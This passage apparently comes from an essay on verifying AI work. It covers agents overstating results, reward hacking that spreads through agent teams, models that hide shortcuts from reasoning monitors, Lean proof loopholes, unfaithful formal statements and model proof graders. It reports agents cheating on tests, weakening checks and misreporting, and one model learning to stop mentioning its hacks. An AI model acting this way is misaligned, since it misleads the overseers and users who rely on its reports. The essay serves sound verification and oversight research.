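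The remaining difference has several likely causes. Every OverclaimBench job is a long review, which makes skipping files tempting, while many real requests are short. For reward hacking the effect of choosing tasks is larger still, because the share of sessions in which an agent takes a shortcut is

(share of sessions that offer a shortcut) × (share of those in which the agent takes it)

A test with planted answers gives the agent an answer to copy in every session. If an agent copied available answers 16% of the time, and only 5% of real sessions offered one, it would copy in 16% of test sessions but only 0.8% of real ones.

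Real records also contain less evidence. Transluce counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. OverclaimBench also used newer models than Claude Opus 4.6, which ran most of the SWE-chat sessions.

Who uses the agent, and for what, may matter even more. In Transluce's own sessions, the same judge found overselling in only 5.7%, and severe overselling in 0.1%. Transluce didn't test why these rates were lower. It also found severe cases of agents weakening a review or test without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. One user accounted for nearly half of these cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break. An average over all users is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team.

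Even a mild false claim takes time to sort out. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving the problem took another 4.3 messages from the user on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that a database had the tables it needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction for creating a table.

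### After a teammate's cheat is accepted

The agents in these studies mostly worked alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

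Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was apparently one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 agents working alone when Vaid added that sentence to their instructions, and fell to 4 of 68 agents in teams when Vaid removed it from theirs.

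Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example also made other models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

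Experiments suggest that an accepted cheat spreads both because other agents treat the acceptance label as permission and because they learn from the code how to pass. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. So the label matters, but most agents cheated even after the approval was withdrawn. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file still cheated.

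This means a false acceptance does harm beyond the one bad program. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before a cheat was accepted than after. When a teammate warned agents in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% cheated if it was labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but Vaid didn't test that.

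To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they gave warnings, it ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would lead both an agent and its neighbours to cheat more.

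The habit didn't always last. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents cheated on their next problem in the same conversation if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

All of these problems had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in a working team of agents.

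### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text sometimes reveals cheating. In one session that Transluce examined, an agent considered fixing the errors that a type checker had found in some test files, then decided to turn the checker off for those files because that was quicker. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this even if the agent's final report leaves it out.

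A model penalised in training for reasoning like this can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Either change works, so training may produce whichever is easier to learn.

Google found evidence of this in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which such a penalty had accidentally applied to the written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

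Somebody who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. As with the learned verifiers earlier, optimising against the reasoning made it less informative. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests penalising the reasoning caused the change. This was only one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

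Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not stop models from hiding reward hacking in their reasoning. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned to do this when training penalised only their final actions, and kept doing it on new tasks. Even without any penalty, more than a tenth of the shortcuts at the start of Google's run went unmentioned. An admission in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model took no shortcuts.

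It is harder for an agent to mislead a checker that has a record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the commands and results that came before it. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives truthful and untruthful reports equal weight. Simply asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims scored about 80%. The researchers based the detector's instructions on other sessions in SWE-chat, so it may do less well on records from elsewhere.

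## What does a proof checker guarantee?

A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to fool than a weak test or a person reading a misleading report. But it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof can be useless if the statement is the wrong one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems as well as programs. The theorem below states that the shares in a Lean version of the earlier `split_bill` function always add up to the bill.

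```lean
theorem shares_add_up (cents people : Nat) (h : people > 0) :
    (splitBill cents people).sum = cents := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the assumptions: `cents` and `people` are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and there is at least one person. The second line gives the conclusion. The two lines together make up the *formal statement*. The proof belongs after `by`, where this example has only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

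A finished proof would cover every possible bill, including the 1,100-cent bill that the earlier tests missed. The faulty function loses a cent on that bill, so the statement is false for that function and nobody could prove it. Passing tests doesn't give that assurance. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) retested the five leading entries from a competition for fast matrix code. All five had passed the competition's accuracy tests, but each failed between 3 and 357 times on 1,050 new test cases from the same generator.

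In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that holds a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. People and models usually write short commands called *tactics*, and Lean's automation uses them to build the object. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every piece of the object fits where the proof uses it. If a bug in the automation produces a badly built object, the kernel normally rejects it.

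A file can still compile without a full proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several ways this happens. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then treats the statement as proved, so later proofs can rely on it. An author can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the axiom can be the very theorem in question. A tactic called `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code, so the result depends on the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. A reader can rule out these shortcuts with one command, which lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the ones the shortcuts add. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

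### Training against the checker

The kernel is a much safer training target than a learned verifier. If the kernel has no bugs, a proof that passes is valid, however strange it looks and however many attempts came before it. This means f from the first section is practically zero, so a pass is close to conclusive even if the prover succeeds once in a million tries.

AlphaProof, the system behind much of Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-known early example. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaProof among the provers improved through reinforcement learning with a simple reward based on whether Lean accepts the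 proof.

Rewarding a prover for proofs that pass the checker can still work when some problems are translated badly. If a program turns a textbook problem into the wrong formal statement, a proof of that statement is still valid, and the prover may learn from finding it. A false statement can't be proved, so it earns no reward, and the prover learns little from a trivial one. By contrast, a bad software test can reward wrong code.

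The software around the kernel has loopholes. In Lean versions before 4.20, a tactic could report success even though the finished theorem had never passed the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models relied on this bug. Another loophole arises when the prover must supply an answer as well as a proof. If the problem is to find all real x such that x² = 4, the prover can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4". Lean accepts this, although it only restates the problem. Lin and colleagues closed the loophole by letting their prover propose only plain numbers as its own answers.

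### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The extreme value theorem is a familiar result from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem to show how a translation can go wrong. A faithful version looks like this:

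```lean
theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that K contains a point x such that, for every y in K, f(y) is at most f(x).

The statement is false without the assumption `hne`, that K isn't empty, because the empty set is compact but has no points at which a function could reach a maximum. Mathematicians take this assumption for granted and leave it out of the ordinary sentence, so a word-for-word translation of that sentence is false.

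Now suppose the translator keeps `hne` but swaps the two halves of the last line:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The swapped version means that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y proves this for any function, continuous or not, so a prover would finish immediately and Lean would accept the proof. That makes the swap more dangerous than the missing assumption, which can at least be noticed because every attempt at a proof fails.

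Lean's arithmetic adds some traps. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers, 2/0 is 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. The statement that n − 5 + 5 = n for every natural number n is therefore false, because the left side is 5 when n is 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, appeared to settle Erdős Problem 124 but had proved a formal version weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal version until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

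Agents can also create such mistakes when compiling is their only goal. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, found that Claude sometimes added the difficult part of a theorem to its assumptions. OpenAI's Codex couldn't prove a theorem about functions of several variables, so it weakened the statement to a single variable, which would have hidden the gap in the proof. The researchers reminded it of its instruction that "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Codex then restored the full statement and left the proof blank, marked with "sorry", and Aristotle filled the gap in about 12 minutes.

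### How often the statement is wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample. These totals aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings flag only a risk, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor. Half of the certified faults were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. In the largest collection, FormalMath, the program certified 141 faults among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of the problems had a certified fault. A program can't certify the fault when a statement is true and provable but doesn't express the intended problem.

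Faults in the problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing weak statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the scores because the originals had been too easy.

Lin and colleagues found a way to catch some unfaithful statements without asking a person or another model. If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful formal version should have only one provable answer. In their example, 12 candies are shared among children who get four each, and the question is how many children there are. The translation left out the four candies per child and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3, the right answer, and 6.

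The test flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and 5.4% of statements from three open-weight translation models. The provers could prove an answer for only 46% of the open-weight models' statements, so about 12% of the statements with a provable answer were demonstrably wrong. Both flag rates are minimums, because the test misses a mistranslation that has a single answer and can't flag a statement unless the provers find both proofs.

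Translations of harder material probably contain more errors. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of a strong model's translations of graduate-level analysis were unfaithful in some way.

### Tools that compare statements

Mohammad and Sheikh built a tool to catch these translation errors. A language model writes some statements that should follow from the original and some that shouldn't, and Lean's automation checks which of them follow from the formal version. In one case, the translation dropped the word "closed" from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The tool exposed the omission by testing 1/x on the interval between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, where the function is continuous but not uniformly continuous.

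The table compares the tool with simpler checks on more than 2,100 statements, some with errors that the researchers introduced by fixed rules. Each check wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful statements. The last column uses the formula from the first section to estimate how many of the accepted statements would be unfaithful if 19% of the statements checked were unfaithful.

| Check | Unfaithful statements caught | Unfaithful share of accepted statements |
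|---|---|---|
| Lean can read the statement | 11.4% | 18% |
| A program can prove the statement | 41.2% | 12% |
| A model translates it back into English for comparison | 58.9% | 9% |
| A model judges it directly | 63.3% | 8% |
| Testing consequences | 89.6% | 2% |

Proving a statement is weak evidence that it is the right one. The 2% is probably optimistic, since real mistakes are less tidy than planted ones. On 384 real translations, the tool's agreement with experts was 0.77 by Cohen's kappa, close to the 0.81 between experts and above the 0.58 for a model judge.

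The tool also passed a translation that replaced the groups in a theorem, where every operation can be undone, with monoids, which don't require this. Mohammad and Sheikh call this a difference of convention, but it seems more serious because the theorem is true for groups but false for monoids. The theorem says that if a structure-preserving map sends only zero to zero, it never sends two different elements to the same place. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

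Comparing a formal statement with another formal statement is much more reliable than comparing it with English. A tool called `comparator` takes a statement that people trust and confirms that a proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Somebody still has to read the trusted statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a public release that includes `comparator` files for its results, so anyone can repeat the check.

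Reading the statement has to include reading the definitions it relies on. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), agents translated most of a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's rules lets a reader prove something for an arbitrary y and conclude that it holds for every x, provided nothing has been assumed about y. Without that condition, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The agent left the condition out when it defined the rule, and Lean accepted the definition because a definition can't be false.

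The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems. Feng and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's definitions and theorems with the finished versions. The best of 17 models scored 20.3%, although the checker may have failed to recognize some translations that were equivalent to the finished versions.

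### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a release with a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

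Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is right. In this case, people had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. The statement is only a few lines long, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about primes, which is some evidence that the project's definitions are correct.

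Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. Compiling it took about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The code also has to prove the statement that people examined. An altered definition or an extra axiom would be easy to overlook among 17 million lines, so the communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The certificate covers the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. Torres describes Alpöge's claim as the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that this comparison didn't address.

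The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that discoveries of new bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked. The DeepSeek proofs show that a prover can still end up relying on a bug, though the bug in that case was outside the kernel.

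The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through checkers written by different people, who are unlikely to have made the same programming mistake. Breitner had also just written con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. The exported Riemann proof was 61.6 GB. 新智元 reports that con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and that another checker, nanoda, did so in just under 28 minutes. Lean's official kernel and several others accepted it too.

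A few hours before the communities published their results, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody understood the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain of it. It is true that nobody understands the proof, but that is no longer much reason to doubt the theorem. The theorem could be unproved only if its short statement were wrong despite the experts' review, or if several independently written checkers shared an error.

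People have done more with some of that autumn's other machine-checked results than with others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in November that experts had read and understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speedups quantum computers can achieve. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, also have Lean versions. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe formalisations of two theorems that people had already proved. Anthropic's system took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and the formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 43.1 million lines. No one is going to read that much code, so people have to concentrate on checking the statements and definitions.

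### The Navier-Stokes dispute

OpenAI released both a written paper and Lean code for its proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the code and finds that they differ.

They first give a small example of how this can happen. A written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is wrong. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts something doesn't have to preserve the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the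 system can succeed only by finding another.

In the Navier-Stokes paper, one lemma (an intermediate result) limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives. The written bound uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

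The first difference is not evidence that the paper is wrong. The passage that Bastounis and colleagues quote works with the Fourier series, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies k. Controlling m + 4 derivatives makes the terms shrink like |k| to the power −(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the result offsets m of those powers, and inverting the operator offsets one more, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, a sum of such terms is finite whenever they shrink faster than |k|⁻², so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an estimate that needs more derivatives.

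Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Their finding matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different version of it. The written argument therefore needs the same review as any other.

The evidence about attempts to translate whole texts faithfully is stronger. In spring 2026, Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which it had checked for faithfulness mainly with other AI models. Members of the Lean community soon found serious errors. For one book, Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, but one reader couldn't find any accurate ones.

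Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can produce faithful translations in general. They imagine a textbook that defines a number using the smallest n for which a given equation has no solution in natural numbers. If there is no such n, the definition is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But no algorithm can decide for every equation whether such an n exists. A careless translation may compile anyway, because Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

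The trap is real, but the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every text. People can still settle particular cases, just as they can prove that a given program will stop even though no algorithm can decide this for all programs. For example, Bastounis and colleagues point out that the equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution and the definition fails. Checking the final statement of the Navier-Stokes theorem is also a particular case, since it means reading one statement and the definitions behind it.

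## Can a model grade a proof written in ordinary language?

Lean covers only a small part of the research literature, and most mathematicians still write their proofs in ordinary language, which someone has to read and judge. A model that could do this well would reduce the work for human readers, and its grades could serve as rewards for training other models to write proofs.

An answer key is not enough to grade a proof. Even in a calculation, faulty reasoning can give the right answer, as when someone crosses out the two sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Many theorems have no answer to compare. A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes already states the conclusion, so a grader can mark only the argument.

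A model's proofs can be much worse than its final answers. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model could reach correct final answers, but the researchers gave its arguments 13 of 42 points because of their many errors and gaps.

### Training a grader, and a grader for the grader

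In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained both to write and to grade proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models trained on final answers often call invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious. Such a model has almost no generation-verification gap for proofs, so it can't improve by filtering its own work.

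The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. A proof that cited a published result without proving it could not get 1.

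The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

It earns 1 for the right score, 0.5 for being one level off, and nothing for calling a worthless proof perfect.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while listing errors that don't exist. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's written assessments, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the verdict. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the verdict was right.

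On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its verdicts stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had just been trained to score highly on it, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The finished verifier became the reward model for a proof generator. When the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, much as coding models overrate patches in the conversation where they wrote them. So the team made self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, lists its faults and predicts its score, s′. The verifier scores the proof, s, and the meta-verifier scores the written self-assessment, m. As long as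 the response follows the required format, the reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

The table shows what the generator earns if its written self-assessment gets full marks (m = 1).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator predicts 1 | Generator predicts 0.5 | Generator predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the accurate prediction gets the highest reward. A good proof with a needlessly harsh self-assessment still gets a higher reward than a flawed proof with an accurate one, so the generator can't do well by writing bad proofs and accurately reporting their flaws. It does best by finding and fixing the faults in its proof before it answers.

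Accuracy here means agreement with the verifier. If the generator notices a subtle error that the verifier misses, admitting it lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.88 or less. The scheme can teach a generator to be as critical as its verifier, but doesn't reward it for being more critical.

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot and expert labelling became slower, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier assesses each new proof many times. Whenever an assessment reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that assessment several times, and it stands if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no faults, the proof gets 1. The team sends any other proof to an expert or discards it.

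In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It exploits the fact that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. The obvious weakness is that if every reading misses an error, the procedure labels the proof correct and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

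### Which results the experts marked

For the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs and assesses each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments before the first revision. It keeps the best proofs, rewrites them using the assessments that found faults, and repeats the process. It stops when one proof passes all 64 assessments, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

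DeepSeek's experts judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Both results would have earned a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and on the problems it had not fully solved, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. The experts also marked its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. It outscored Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

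Two further results were graded only by the model's own verifier. On 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league, DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, its scores rose as it revised its proofs up to seven times.

The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence, because only DeepSeek's model had trained to satisfy the verifier that did the marking. Such training can distort a score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a generator trained against a verifier that marks each step, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when its answers were reworded. The expert marks are the reason to take the method seriously, because they don't have this problem.

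### One objection is enough

Rejecting a proof if any reading finds an error is much stricter than taking a majority vote, and it suits proofs better. Suppose a proof contains an error that a model catches in 10% of readings. A majority vote will almost always accept the proof, however many readings are counted. If one objection is enough to reject it, the proof has about a 0.1% chance (0.9⁶⁴) of passing 64 independent readings.

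The rule can also reject sound proofs. If each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a fault, a sound proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

Huang and colleagues call this rule *pessimistic verification*. They found that majority voting barely improved a model's grading, while rejecting a proof if any reading found a fault improved it steadily as they added readings. They also developed a version that uses less compute, with at most seven readings. The model reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as one round finds a fault.

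With GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 Olympiad proofs graded by people, this version accepted 85.0% of correct proofs, down from 91.7% with a single reading. The share of wrong proofs it accepted fell from about 34% to 18%, so a pass multiplied the odds that a proof was right by 4.6 instead of 2.7. In the IMO experiment, adding the same kind of check and letting Gemini 3 Pro revise raised its total from 13 points to 22. Twelve full readings per proof raised it only to 17 and used a third more computing.

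The researchers reread 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten had a critical error, six had a minor one, and in four the model's complaint was baseless. For GPT-5, only two of 20 complaints were baseless, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 18 of 20 were. Under a strict rule, strong models therefore reject few sound proofs and weak ones reject many, and figures based on human marks overstate how often the strong models are wrong to reject.

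The 0.1% in the example assumes independent readings, but readings by one model tend to miss the same errors. Using different models should help. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models grade the same collection. By majority vote, they passed 91% of the good proofs and about 16% of the bad ones. Requiring all three to agree lowered those rates to 78% and about 7%. Human graders had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

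On 600 proofs set aside for the test, unanimity tied with the other rules on overall agreement with the human graders. Grayzel had predicted that it would beat them all. Unanimity is the better choice only where a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection.

### Grading without a model solution

Grayzel's judges could compare each proof with a correct solution, which a reader of new mathematics wouldn't have. With that solution, the best of them agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at between a hundredth and a quarter of the cost. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the best models.

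*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this help matters. The researchers took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors, such as applying a lemma without justification, to make 48 solutions that deserved various marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement between two experts who marked the solutions independently was 0.76.

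None of the 14 models scored as high as 0.70, even with the reference solution and the official marking scheme. Without these materials, the best score was 0.53. A grader with no reference has to work out how the problem can be solved before it can tell whether an unfamiliar step is clever or wrong.

Three of the four models the researchers examined more closely were too generous. Even with the marking scheme and a vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Gemini's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to defend each possible mark and then compare the defences. This method also needs a reference solution.

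Models are also too generous when they grade harder material. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested how well models grade advanced mathematical proofs written by other models. In the table, "right reason" means that the model's explanation and the location of the error also matched the experts' notes. The last column shows how much a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Effect of a pass on the odds |
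|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% | ×3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% | ×2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 43.0% | ×2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% | ×1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% | ×1.6 |

A model's skill at writing proofs was a poor guide to its skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs at least as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but accepted twice as many invalid proofs. All five models now have stronger successors, so these performance levels are probably out of date.

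### The Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest held in the summer of 2026, asked for proofs of ten formulas involving constants such as π and e. A computer can confirm each formula to many decimal places, but that doesn't prove it. The organisers had unpublished proofs of eight formulas, and the other two were open conjectures. They received 228 submissions to grade, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

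Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe the grading procedure they built in response:

1. Scripts run the Python code, build the Lean code and record what happens, including whether any Lean proof contains `sorry` or an added axiom.
2. An agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so a confident claim in the text can't colour the reading of the code.
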